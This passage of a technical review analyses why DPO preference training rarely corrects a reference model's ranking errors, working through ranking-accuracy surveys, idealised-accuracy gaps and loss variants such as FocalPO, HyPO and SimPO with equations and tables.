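Memorisation is a poor explanation for the differences between datasets. Length-normalised accuracy on SHP is 56 to 60 per cent on the training split but only 41 to 45 per cent on the test split. GPT-2 has nearly the same gap, 56.9 against 40.6, even though it came out three years before the dataset. The two splits must therefore differ in some way other than whether models had seen the comments.

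### Why fine-tuning on preferred completions barely helps

Developers often make a reference model by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on the preferred completions. Chen and colleagues tried this with several pre-trained models and found no significant rise in ranking accuracy.

Suppose fine-tuning makes text in the style of a helpful assistant more predictable, adding 0.2 to the log-probability of each token. If both completions have 100 tokens in that style, both gain 20 and the reference log-ratio $c$ stays the same. If the preferred completion has 150 tokens and the rejected one has 100, they gain 30 and 20, so $c$ falls by 10. This improvement comes from length, and $c$ would rise by 10 if the rejected completion were the longer one.

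General fine-tuning does not clearly improve ranking either. On the HH-RLHF test set, Mistral has a length-normalised accuracy of 52.9 per cent, while Zephyr SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral, has 49.5 per cent. Llama 2 has 52.1 per cent, and its fine-tuned descendant Tülu 2 has 51.8 per cent.

Adding a term to the DPO loss that rewards a high probability for the preferred completion hardly changes ranking accuracy. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with and without this term, and accuracy on held-out pairs was 56.3 per cent with it and 55.9 per cent without it. They chose the term's weight, 0.03, based on a benchmark of generated answers, so a heavier weight might have improved ranking more.

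### The same models before and after DPO

Zephyr and Tülu 2 allow a direct comparison, because the survey includes both the fine-tuned model and the version after DPO. All figures are percentages, before and after:

| Dataset | Zephyr, ranking accuracy | Zephyr, length-normalised | Tülu 2, ranking accuracy | Tülu 2, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | 46.2 → 46.5 | 49.5 → 50.9 | 46.7 → 46.1 | 51.8 → 51.4 |
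| SHP, test | 23.5 → 23.4 | 43.9 → 42.5 | 23.4 → 23.4 | 44.4 → 45.3 |
| AlpacaFarm | 41.5 → 42.1 | 54.5 → 54.3 | 41.9 → 42.1 | 53.2 → 53.4 |
| Synthetic Instruct | 78.9 → 79.6 | 94.3 → 95.1 | 77.8 → 77.7 | 94.3 → 94.4 |
| StackExchange | 22.3 → 22.3 | 32.2 → 33.0 | 22.4 → 22.1 | 32.8 → 32.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.5 → 1.8 | 2.7 → 3.5 | 1.3 → 1.6 | 2.9 → 2.7 |

No figure moves by more than 1.4 points, and about as many fall as rise. DPO changed what these models write, but it left their accuracy on the survey's pairs almost where it was. (Corrections and reversals could cancel out within a dataset, which these totals would not show.)

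This is weaker evidence about DPO's effect on its own training pairs. Both models were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, so the other five rows test whether the effect carries over to different prompts and judges. On UltraFeedback, Zephyr's length-normalised accuracy rose from 27 to 35 exact orders per 1,000. But Zephyr was trained on only one pair per prompt, and a model can learn that pair perfectly without putting all four answers in order.

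### Reward order against probability order

In a more direct test, Meng and colleagues ranked the completions in UltraFeedback's training pairs by a DPO model's implicit rewards and by its average log-probabilities. Almost half of the pairs ranked correctly by implicit reward were ranked incorrectly by average log-probability.

For such pairs, then, correct rewards are nearly useless for predicting which completion has the higher per-token probability under the model. The reward and probability orders are unrelated if the probability order was also right for about half of the pairs with wrong rewards, and loosely related if it was right for far fewer. The test also uses the length-normalised order, whereas the two critical losses, log 2 and $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, concern whole-completion probabilities, so it doesn't directly show how many pairs fall between them.

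Benchmarks for reward models supply a second comparison. *RM-Bench* scored four DPO models, each trained on a different preference dataset, first with Tülu 2 13B as the reference model and then without any reference. In the second case the score depends only on the policy's own probabilities:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the reference model | 62.1% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
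| Accuracy without it | 54.4% | 53.6% | 44.6% | 47.8% |

Every model loses between 6 and 14 points, and two end up below 50 per cent. Lambert and colleagues also reported clear drops on RewardBench for ten DPO models when they left out the reference model.

*RM-Bench* interprets the drop as a sign that the reference model is critical to the reward signal. The reference does matter, but it doesn't have to rank completions well itself for the drop to occur. Subtracting its log-probabilities from the trained model's leaves the change that DPO made, and that change agrees with the labels somewhat more often than the trained model's log-probabilities alone do.

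### The gap to idealised accuracy

Low ranking accuracy might simply be what the DPO objective asks for, because the ideal optimum keeps part of the reference model's order. To check, Chen and colleagues computed the idealised ranking accuracy on AlpacaFarm, where four raters voted on each pair. They did not know β for every model, so they tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 and reported the lowest, median and highest result:

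| Model | Ranking accuracy | Idealised (lowest / median / highest) | Length-normalised accuracy | Idealised, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr DPO | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% |
| Tülu 2 DPO | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |

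The gap between the measured accuracy and the median ideal runs from 19 points, for Gemma with length normalisation, to 59, for Llama 2 Chat without it. Chen and colleagues call this the alignment gap and blame it on DPO's difficulty in correcting the reference model. (Gemma's measured figures match those for the base model in the full results. The tuned model's own are 39 and 56 per cent, which hardly changes the picture.)

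The most basic reason to doubt the size of the gap is that the ideal describes a policy trained perfectly on the AlpacaFarm votes, but the released models were trained on other data. Zephyr and Tülu 2 learned from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, and Llama 2 Chat and Gemma learned from their developers' own data. A model can reach the optimum for its training pairs and still misrank unseen pairs, so the gap combines the effects of poor optimisation and poor generalisation. The developers of Llama 2 Chat and Gemma have also not released the fine-tuned models that RLHF started from, so the reference log-ratios for these two must be computed with a substitute model.

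The treatment of unanimous votes makes the ideal easier to reach. The minority share of 0.001 that Chen and colleagues assume for them implies odds of 999 to 1 from four votes. A common alternative, add-one smoothing, counts one imaginary vote for each side. The estimated preference rate is then $(4+1)/(4+2)=5/6$, and the odds are 5 to 1. The table gives the largest reference log-ratio that the ideal optimum can overcome in each case:

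| β | Unanimous vote, minority share 0.001 | Unanimous vote, add-one smoothing | Three votes to one, no smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 691 | 161 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 16 | 11 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

At β = 0.1, the same four votes can outweigh a reference error of up to 69 under one convention but only 16 under the other. Suppose the log-probabilities of two 100-token answers differ by an average of 0.3 per token in the wrong direction, so that $c=30$. Only the first convention counts this pair as one that a perfect policy would rank correctly.

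The choice of β matters even more. A smaller β can only raise the idealised accuracy, so the median of the five results is the one for β = 1 and the lowest is the one for β = 10. Neither value is typical of DPO runs. Yuan and colleagues report that Zephyr's DPO configuration uses 0.01, at which almost any majority outweighs almost any reference error, with or without smoothing. Zephyr should therefore be compared with the highest figure, 100 per cent, which makes the gap 58 points rather than 57. The objective does not explain Zephyr's low accuracy, and it remains unclear how much of the gap comes from testing the model on unfamiliar pairs.

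For larger β, the idealised figures without length normalisation look too high. Zephyr SFT ranks 41.5 per cent of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, so the ideal optimum would have to correct almost half of all the pairs to reach 90 per cent at β = 10. But at that β, even a unanimous vote can overcome a reference log-ratio of at most 0.69, which is the effect of a single token with a probability of one half. Whole answers usually differ by far more. If reference log-ratios were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 50, only about one pair in 200 would lie between 0 and 0.69, and about one in 18 between 0 and 6.9, the limit at β = 1. The idealised accuracy would then be close to the reference model's own accuracy at both values of β, and most of the gap would disappear.

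The survey's figures for tied votes have a similar problem. The stated rule counts a model as right about a tied pair if its probabilities for the two answers differ by less than 0.01. Nearly every full answer has a probability far below that, so the model should be right about almost every tie, and including ties should raise ranking accuracy. But including them lowers Zephyr SFT's accuracy from 41.5 to 35.9 per cent, so the results without ties are safer to use.

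The AlpacaFarm comparison shows that these four models rank unfamiliar pairs no better than their reference models do. It is much weaker evidence on whether DPO fell short of its own optimum. A fairer test of the objective would compute the ideal and measured accuracy on the same training pairs, with the β and reference model used in training.

### What is known about newer models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of models released in 2025 or 2026. The newest figures come from research runs on older models, such as the 55.9 per cent that Yuan and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B after DPO. That is higher than the 2024 survey found on most datasets, but the pairs and the base model differ, so it is not evidence of a trend.

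*AMaPO* (2025), which proposes a preference loss with an adaptive margin, still uses ranking accuracy as its main tool for analysing training. For most methods in the DPO family, it treats ranking completions by transformed log-probability as equivalent to ranking them by probability. This holds if the same increasing function is applied to both log-probabilities, but not if each is divided by its own completion's length. "Ranking accuracy" can therefore refer to different measurements in different papers.

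For models with public weights, the missing measurements would take little compute, because one pass over each completion gives the log-probabilities and ranking accuracy doesn't require the reference model. Reward accuracy does require it, and Lambert and colleagues note that the developers of some released DPO models don't clearly document which one they used. Outsiders can't run either test on a closed model unless its developer provides log-probabilities for text the user supplies. The survey's results are therefore best read as a record of small open models from 2023 and 2024, and the ranking accuracy of current models is unknown.

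## Training runs followed pair by pair: how often a wrong order is corrected

The survey of released models mostly used pairs outside their training data, so it couldn't show whether DPO corrects the pairs it trains on. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran DPO on HH-RLHF with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B. They first fine-tuned each model to make its reference model, then ran DPO three times with different random seeds. On 1,000 randomly chosen training pairs, they compared how the reference model ranked the two completions with how the policy ranked them throughout training.

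In the Pythia run described in most detail, the loss fell steadily and the reward margins grew. But at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss (the loss on pairs kept out of training), the policy had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Before any fine-tuning, Pythia-2.8B ranks 46.6 per cent of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly. If the fine-tuned version used as the reference model did about as well, about 530 of the 1,000 pairs were ranked wrongly at the start, and training corrected fewer than 53 of them. Ranking accuracy would then rise by at most about five percentage points, and by less if training also reversed some correct rankings.

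Chen and colleagues also plot the average loss for four groups of pairs, defined by whether the reference model and the current policy rank them correctly. Two of the groups would look much the same in any run, because a pair that goes from wrong to right always has a loss below log 2, and a pair that goes from right to wrong always has a loss above it. The average loss also falls for pairs that stay wrong, so the policy typically reduces the reference model's error on them without reversing the order.

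The pair-by-pair counts cover only training pairs from one dataset and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues separately measured ranking accuracy on test pairs for Pythia-2.8B. They expect similar results on other datasets because the theory doesn't depend on the data, but they say they haven't tested this.

### What the uncorrected pairs look like

A second plot shows the loss on each of the 1,000 pairs against the pair's reference log-ratio, with a curve for the exact threshold from Theorem 4.1. In all three models, most of the pairs that the trained policy ranks correctly are ones the reference model already ranked correctly.

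Chen and colleagues print three of the pairs with the largest reference errors and note that such pairs are longer and have less clear-cut labels than the easy ones. One is the VPN pair. In another, a parent asks for bath toys, and the preferred reply is a list of about twenty items that breaks off mid-sentence, while the rejected reply is a short, coherent paragraph. In the third, the user asks for real-world examples of brainwashing, but the preferred reply begins with a fictional one, Orwell's novel *1984*.

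This comparison partly reflects completion length, because Chen and colleagues define a hard pair by its reference log-ratio $c$, not by what happened to it in training. When the preferred completion is long and the rejected one is short, $c$ will usually be large, no matter how clear the label is.

### How the gradient weight shrinks before a correction

DPO multiplies the gradient of $m$ on each pair by a weight of $\beta\sigma(-\beta(m+c))$, which starts at $\beta/2$ and is $\beta\sigma(-\beta c)$ at the moment of correction, when $m=0$. The ratio of the two is

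$$\frac{\beta\sigma(-\beta c)}{\beta/2}=2\sigma(-\beta c)=\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta c}}.$$

| βc | $c$ at β = 0.1 | $c$ at β = 0.01 | Weight at the moment of correction, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 54% |
| 3 | 30 | 300 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 50 | 500 | 1.3% |

The weight on a wrongly ranked pair therefore falls before the pair's order is corrected, and most of the fall can come well before then. Without a reference term, the weight at $m=0$ would be β/2 for every pair, whatever its starting error.

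The size of the parameter update also depends on the gradient of $m$ and on the optimiser. Chen and colleagues used RMSProp, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If the weights of all pairs shrink together, RMSProp largely offsets the decrease. If only some pairs lose weight, the others have more influence on each step.

The three printed hard pairs had losses of 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95, averaged over three runs, all above log 2. At those losses the weights are 0.95β, 0.89β and 0.61β, which are higher than the starting weight of 0.5β. A shrinking weight therefore can't explain why the policy moved the wrong way on these pairs.

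A general fall in probabilities could produce this result. At β = 0.1, a loss of 3.05 means that $m$ has dropped by 30. The preferred reply in the VPN pair has roughly 200 tokens and the rejected one only a few. If training lowered the log-probability of every token in both replies by 0.15, the preferred reply's total log-probability would fall by 30 and the rejected one's by less than 1. Earlier studies that Chen and colleagues cite found that DPO can make both completions less likely.

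### Other reasons why an order stays wrong

Early stopping, a small learning rate and noisy labels can also leave a pair in the wrong order. The loss on the uncorrected pairs gives some indication of the cause:

| Why the pair is still wrong | Loss to expect |
|---|---|
| Its gradient weight has shrunk | Far below 0.693 |
| Training took too few steps, or steps that were too small | Slightly below 0.693 |
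| Other pairs push the policy the opposite way | Above 0.693 |

A pair whose loss has fallen to 0.6 still has 90 per cent of its starting weight in the gradient, so the gradient explanation doesn't apply to it yet. At a loss of 0.2, the weight is down to 36 per cent. Chen and colleagues don't use the losses this way, and a group's average loss may come from a mixture of all three cases.

GPT-2 and Pythia were trained for five epochs (passes through the data), but most of these runs reached their lowest validation loss after the first. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only much later, when the validation loss had long been rising. The policy could therefore correct many more pairs with further training, and the figure of 10 per cent depends on when training stops. Stopping at the lowest validation loss is reasonable, since the later corrections came with worse predictions on other pairs.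 But those corrections count against the claim that such corrections are "virtually impossible".

A badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the results for the two smaller models. Chen and colleagues tried four rates for each, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, along with several batch sizes and values of β. For Llama 2 they tried only two rates and one value of β, and trained for a single epoch, so too little training remains a possible explanation. They chose the settings for every model using a held-out set, and those settings may not be the best for correcting training pairs.

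The runs can't separate label noise from the other causes, because nobody relabelled the data. If a label is wrong, correctly labelled pairs of the same kind train the policy to prefer the opposite order, so the pair is likely to stay "uncorrected" until the model memorises it. Failing to correct such a pair is desirable.

Even perfect labels and long training wouldn't remove every conflict between pairs that share parameters. Gopalan and colleagues simulated their three-answer example with different numbers of comparisons per pair. DPO gave the best answer a probability of 48 per cent when every pair was compared equally often, but 21 per cent when one pair was compared ten times as often as each of the others.

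### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the count of corrected probability orders on newer models. The closest study is *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which followed reward order on pairs held out of training. It ran DPO 40 times, using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten subsets of UltraFeedback for each. For 300 held-out pairs, it recorded the step after which the reward margin stayed above 0.4.

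At β = 0.01, the value used in the later experiments, a margin of 0.4 means that $m$ has risen by 40, which also corrects the probability order unless the reference error is larger than 40. The models learned the pairs in a very similar order across runs, so the failures aren't random. Label noise could still explain them, because a wrong label is wrong in every run.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the reason why some pairs are hard. They ranked training pairs by validation loss, computed with models that had trained on the other half of the data, and found that including the hardest ones made a model's generated answers worse. Most of their tests used Mistral 7B and a set of about 7,000 pairs from Argilla:

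- Raising or lowering the learning rate neither prevented nor delayed the decline.
- Mixing random pairs into an easy-to-hard sequence didn't help, which counts against the idea that the model was forgetting the easy pairs.
- Reversing the labels of the hardest 40 per cent of pairs didn't help either.
- With Qwen2.5 models, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81 per cent for the 14-billion one.

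They conclude that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. The result for model size supports this, but the label test only makes it unlikely that most of the hard pairs had wrong labels. A substantial minority could still have been mislabeled. If a quarter were, reversing all the labels would make three-quarters of them wrong.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points more towards label noise. In its experiments with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, DPO gave better results on almost all benchmarks after the removal of pairs that a separate reward model ranked in the opposite order to their labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model to reverse doubtful labels, which raised the length-controlled win rate by less than one point. Removal may work better because many of these pairs are close to a tie, where neither label is informative.

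Deliberately mislabelling some pairs would allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter knows which labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates this with a method that gives less weight to suspect labels. When the errors fell only on clear-cut comparisons, the method flagged 95 per cent of the errors and only 0.8 per cent of the correct labels. Real errors are probably more common on close comparisons, where they are harder to detect.

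### FocalPO: giving less weight to wrong pairs

The low correction rate suggests that training might do better to spend less effort on the pairs it gets wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, tried this with a modified DPO loss. With $p=\sigma(\beta(m+c))$ and an exponent $g$ (which they write as γ), it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FocalPO}}=-p^{\,g}\log p.$$

The factor $p^{\,g}$ is close to 1 when the implicit rewards are clearly in the right order and shrinks as they become more wrong. They set $g=0.05$, trained on preference pairs for one epoch, and used two standard benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both ask an automatic judge to compare a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model, on 805 and 500 prompts respectively. These are the win rates in per cent:

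| | Llama-3 8B Instruct, DPO | Llama-3 8B Instruct, FocalPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 47.5 | 49.8 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.2 | 54.7 | 20.6 | 22.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 33.1 | 34.6 | 16.4 | 17.1 |

FocalPO did better than DPO in every comparison, mostly by one or two points. A variant that gave more weight to wrongly ranked pairs, using the factor $1-p$ instead of $p^{0.05}$, did worse than DPO.

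"Wrong" here refers to reward order. Liu and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues as showing that DPO fails to correct the implicit reward model's wrong rankings from before training. But every implicit reward is zero before training, so there are no such rankings to correct. Chen and colleagues' finding was about the policy's probabilities. FocalPO gives pairs with $c=50$ and $c=-50$ the same initial weight. The benchmark results don't show whether FocalPO corrects more wrong probability orders than DPO.

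The two alternatives also differ greatly in strength. Differentiating each loss gives these weights on a pair, leaving out the common factor β:

| Reward margin | DPO | FocalPO | Variant that stresses wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.004 |

The variant cuts the weight at a margin of 3 to about a tenth of DPO's, whereas FocalPO reduces the weight at −3 by only a quarter. So the variant's poor result may come from giving too little weight to correctly ordered pairs, rather than from emphasizing wrongly ordered ones. FocalPO still gives moderately wrong pairs more weight than right ones. At $g=0.05$ its weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, although Liu and colleagues write that it is highest for margins close to zero. A gain of 6.5 points for Llama-3 is surprising for such a mild change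 in weights, and would be more convincing if other groups reproduced it.

A low FocalPO loss also does not strictly guarantee even the correct reward order. The term $p^{\,g}\log p$ approaches zero as $p$ does, so an extremely wrong pair can have a very low loss. At $g=0.05$, a reward margin of −100 gives about the same loss as a tie, though margins that large are unlikely in practice.

### Selecting pairs by difficulty

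Leaving pairs out is a more drastic way to reduce their weight. Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO trains only on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest validation loss. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 10.4 to 17.0 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 15.9 to 24.1 per cent for Llama-3 8B. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1 to 27.1 per cent for Mistral and from 18.2 to 24.9 per cent for Llama. However, the DPO baselines came from an earlier paper. The Arena-Hard gains are the better evidence because Gao and colleagues chose the 50 per cent cut-off using AlpacaEval prompts.

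Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead recommend keeping the 10 per cent of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap, which is the reward margin under an already trained DPO model. A pair's validation loss is $-\log\sigma$ of its reward margin, so pairs with a small margin have a high validation loss. Both studies therefore sort pairs by the same quantity, computed with different models, but keep opposite ends of the list.

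Qi and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B model from the Tülu 3 project on four datasets. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 |
| Skywork | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 |
| RLHFlow | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 |

The hardest pairs beat a random sample by about one point in all four comparisons. If each of the 805 prompts produced one verdict, the standard error of a single win rate would be about 1.4 points. Any one of these differences could therefore be due to chance, although it is less likely that all four are. The random samples came within 1.3 points of the full datasets or beat them, which suggests that most of the pairs added little.

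The theoretical case for choosing hard pairs is weaker. Qi and colleagues argue that a small reward gap means a large gradient, but they compute the gap with a different model from the one they train. The model they train starts with the same gradient weight on every pair.

They also compared their method with Selective DPO and beat it on all four datasets, but they kept only 10 per cent of the pairs for each method. Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few easy pairs hurts performance, so the comparison doesn't settle the disagreement. Differences in the starting models and in the models used to measure difficulty may also matter.

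*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports that, in experiments with subsets of 5,000 pairs, ordinary DPO did better on pairs with a large difference in quality scores than on close ones. It still argues for keeping the close pairs and training on them differently, partly because earlier work found that removing them can harm truthfulness.

None of these criteria picks out the pairs whose probability order is hardest to correct. Suppose a pair has $c=50$ and training on other data raises its $m$ by 40, to $-10$. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but its validation loss at β = 0.1 is only 0.018, so Selective DPO would count it as easy.

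*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) uses the reference log-ratio to filter a set of 5,733 pairs made to reduce hallucination. It keeps the central 95 per cent of the distribution, on the grounds that pairs with extreme values are less useful for training. This removes about 143 pairs at each end. If the reference model ranks close to half of the pairs wrongly, as it does on HH-RLHF, nearly all the wrongly ranked pairs remain in the training data.

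## Experiments that weaken, replace or remove the reference model

In the Pythia run that Chen and colleagues tracked pair by pair, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the reference model's ranking errors by the time training would normally stop. If the reference term in the loss is the cause, changing that term should raise ranking accuracy. Researchers have tried giving the reference model less weight, ignoring it on the pairs it ranks wrongly, removing it, and replacing it with a better one. For each change, simple algebra shows which order a low loss guarantees. The effect on the rankings of real models is much less certain, because most of the experiments report only win rates.

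### Changing the weight of the reference model

Chen and colleagues multiply the reference log-ratio by a reference weight λ:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m+\lambda c)\big).$$

Ordinary DPO has λ = 1, and λ = 0 removes the reference model. The loss still falls as $m$ rises, so setting $m=0$ gives the exact threshold. The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda\le-\log\sigma(\beta\lambda c).$$

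At λ = 0, the threshold is log 2 for every pair regardless of the reference model's error, and ranking completions by reward gives the same order as ranking them by probability.

The weight also changes where training starts. With $m=-c$, the quantity inside the loss is $-\beta(1-\lambda)c$, which is zero for every pair only when λ = 1. For a pair with $c=10$ at β = 0.1, the figures are:

| λ | Loss before training | Loss at which the order becomes correct | Gradient weight before training, as a multiple of β |
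|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.313 | 0.693 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.474 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.474 | 0.201 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.127 | 0.27 |

At λ = 2, the untrained policy already has a loss of 0.313 on this pair. Under ordinary DPO, a policy has that loss when it has just started ranking the pair correctly.

A weight λ above 1 amplifies the reference model's preference rather than simply holding the policy closer to it. The ideal optimum becomes $m^*=-\lambda c+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. If raters are evenly split, DPO leaves the log-ratio at $-c$, but λ = 2 moves it to $-2c$. For $c=10$, the policy would favour $y_l$ by 485 million to one instead of 22,000 to one, even though the raters don't favour it.

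Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with nine values of λ, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. They took the best model for each value, measured its ranking accuracy, and had a GPT-4 judge assess 500 of its responses to training prompts. For λ of 1.25 and above, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. Among the models whose weights had changed most from the starting point, higher ranking accuracy was associated with a lower win rate. The paper reports these results only as curves, so it isn't clear how many points each setting gained or lost.

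They speculate that pushing reward margins too far damages the model's writing ability, which comes mainly from pre-training. That is plausible, but the result has at least two other possible explanations. One is that the learning rate may have been too high at λ = 0, because they kept the hyperparameters that had worked best for λ = 1 (DPO), and a low λ gives wrongly ranked pairs a larger gradient.

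The lower win rates might instead come from differences in completion length, not from the distance to the reference model. Without the reference term, the gradient weight depends on the policy's own log-ratio, which is very negative when the preferred completion is much longer than the rejected one. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0, the VPN pair ($c=457.6$) starts with a weight of almost exactly β, whereas a pair with $c=-100$, typical of a short preferred reply and a long rejected one, starts with 0.000045β. Most of the gradient early in training would therefore come from pairs that teach the policy to prefer long answers.

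### HyPO: ignoring the reference model where it is wrong

Yuan and colleagues remove the reference term only on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. Their method, HyPO (hybrid DPO), replaces the reference model's margin for $y_w$ with zero whenever it is negative. In terms of $c$, which has the opposite sign, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m+\min(c,0))\big).$$

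When $c\le 0$ this is the DPO loss, and when $c>0$ it is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$.

A loss of at most log 2 now guarantees the correct probability order on every pair. It means that $m\ge-\min(c,0)$, and the right-hand side is never negative. The exact threshold is $-\log\sigma(\beta\min(c,0))$, which is never below log 2. (Yuan and colleagues also give a smooth version of the rule, which demands slightly more of $m$ than the sharp one, so the guarantee carries over.)

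The average loss also becomes more informative, because the share of misranked pairs is now at most the average loss divided by log 2, without the extra allowance that DPO needs for pairs the reference model ranks wrongly. In the invented dataset where every pair has $c=50$ and $m=-20$, the average DPO loss at β = 0.1 is only 0.049, but the average HyPO loss is 2.127.

HyPO also changes what perfect training would do when raters disagree. Suppose that $c>0$ and a share α of the labels favour $y_w$. The reference model agrees with the dissenting labels, so HyPO keeps the reference term for them and drops it for the others. The average loss is lowest where

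$$\alpha\,\sigma(-\beta m)=(1-\alpha)\,\sigma\big(\beta(m+c)\big).$$

The left side falls as $m$ rises and the right side grows, so the optimum is positive exactly when the left side is larger at $m=0$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}>2\sigma(\beta c).$$

The right side is always below 2, so a two-thirds majority is enough to correct any reference error. At β = 0.1 the required majorities are:

| Reference log-ratio $c$ | DPO | HyPO |
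|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.1% | 59.4% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 66.7% |

For an evenly split or nearly split pair, then, HyPO still leaves the reference model's order in place.

To isolate the effect of the rule, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback once with DPO and once with HyPO, using the same fine-tuned starting model, reference model, learning rate and β (0.01). Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9 per cent after DPO and 60.4 per cent after HyPO. On pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly, the average $m$ rose faster and further with HyPO. In direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, the judge preferred HyPO's answers 55.9 per cent of the time. If each of the 805 prompts gave one verdict, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 52 to 59 per cent. HyPO took no longer to train than DPO.

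This is the clearest evidence that the reference term reduces ranking accuracy, because the two runs differ only in that term. However, the gain is small and comes from a single run. About 40 per cent of held-out pairs remained misranked. A HyPO loss below log 2 does guarantee that a pair is ranked correctly, but training did not bring the loss that low on these pairs.

The small β may explain why the gain wasn't larger. At β = 0.01, a pair with $c=50$ still has 76 per cent of its starting gradient weight when DPO corrects its order, so there was little "premature satisfaction" for HyPO to prevent. At β = 0.1, the pair would have 1.3 per cent, and HyPO might make a bigger difference to the training pairs.

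HyPO has a weakness when labels are wrong. If the reference model disagrees with a mistaken label, DPO's reference term reduces the pressure to fit that label, but HyPO's does not. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but don't report how often such cases occurred in their data.

### SimPO and other losses without a reference model

SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, scores a completion by its average log-probability per token. Let $A_w$ and $A_l$ be these averages for the preferred and rejected completions, and let $a=A_w-A_l$. The loss includes a target margin γ:

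$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta a-\gamma)=\log\big(1+e^{\gamma-\beta a}\big).$$

The exponent is at most γ exactly when $a\ge 0$. The policy therefore has the correct length-normalised order if and only if the loss is at most $\log(1+e^\gamma)$. Meng and colleagues recommend γ between 0.5 and 1.5, which puts this threshold between 0.974 and 1.701. The threshold is the same for every pair, and a developer can calculate it without a reference model. The share of pairs in the wrong length-normalised order is at most the average loss divided by the threshold.

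The order of the total probabilities is a different matter. If the completions have $n_w$ and $n_l$ tokens, then

$$m=n_wA_w-n_lA_l=n_w a-(n_w-n_l)\,|A_l|.$$

When the preferred completion is no longer than the rejected one, the second term cannot lower $m$, so the SimPO threshold also guarantees that the preferred completion has the higher total probability. When the preferred completion is longer, $m$ is positive only if $a$ exceeds $|A_l|(n_w-n_l)/n_w$.

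Take a preferred completion of 150 tokens and a rejected one of 50, with β = 2 and γ = 1:

| | $A_w$ | $A_l$ | Total log-probability, $y_w$ | Total log-probability, $y_l$ | SimPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | −1.0 | −1.5 | −150 | −75 | 0.693 |
| Later in training | −1.2 | −3.0 | −180 | −150 | 0.072 |

Both losses are well below the threshold of 1.313, and the length-normalised order is correct in both rows. But even at the end, the policy gives $y_l$ about $10^{13}$ times the probability of $y_w$. No fixed SimPO loss is low enough to rule this out, because training can widen the per-token gap by making the rejected completion less likely, which also raises the gap needed for $y_w$ to be more probable than $y_l$.

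This may be why the SimPO version of Llama-3-8B that Yuan and colleagues measured still misranks about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs when completions are ranked by total probability. Meng and colleagues show that SimPO orders held-out pairs more accurately than DPO, but they score each method by its own reward, using length-normalised ranking accuracy for SimPO and reward accuracy for DPO. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the gain in either accuracy.

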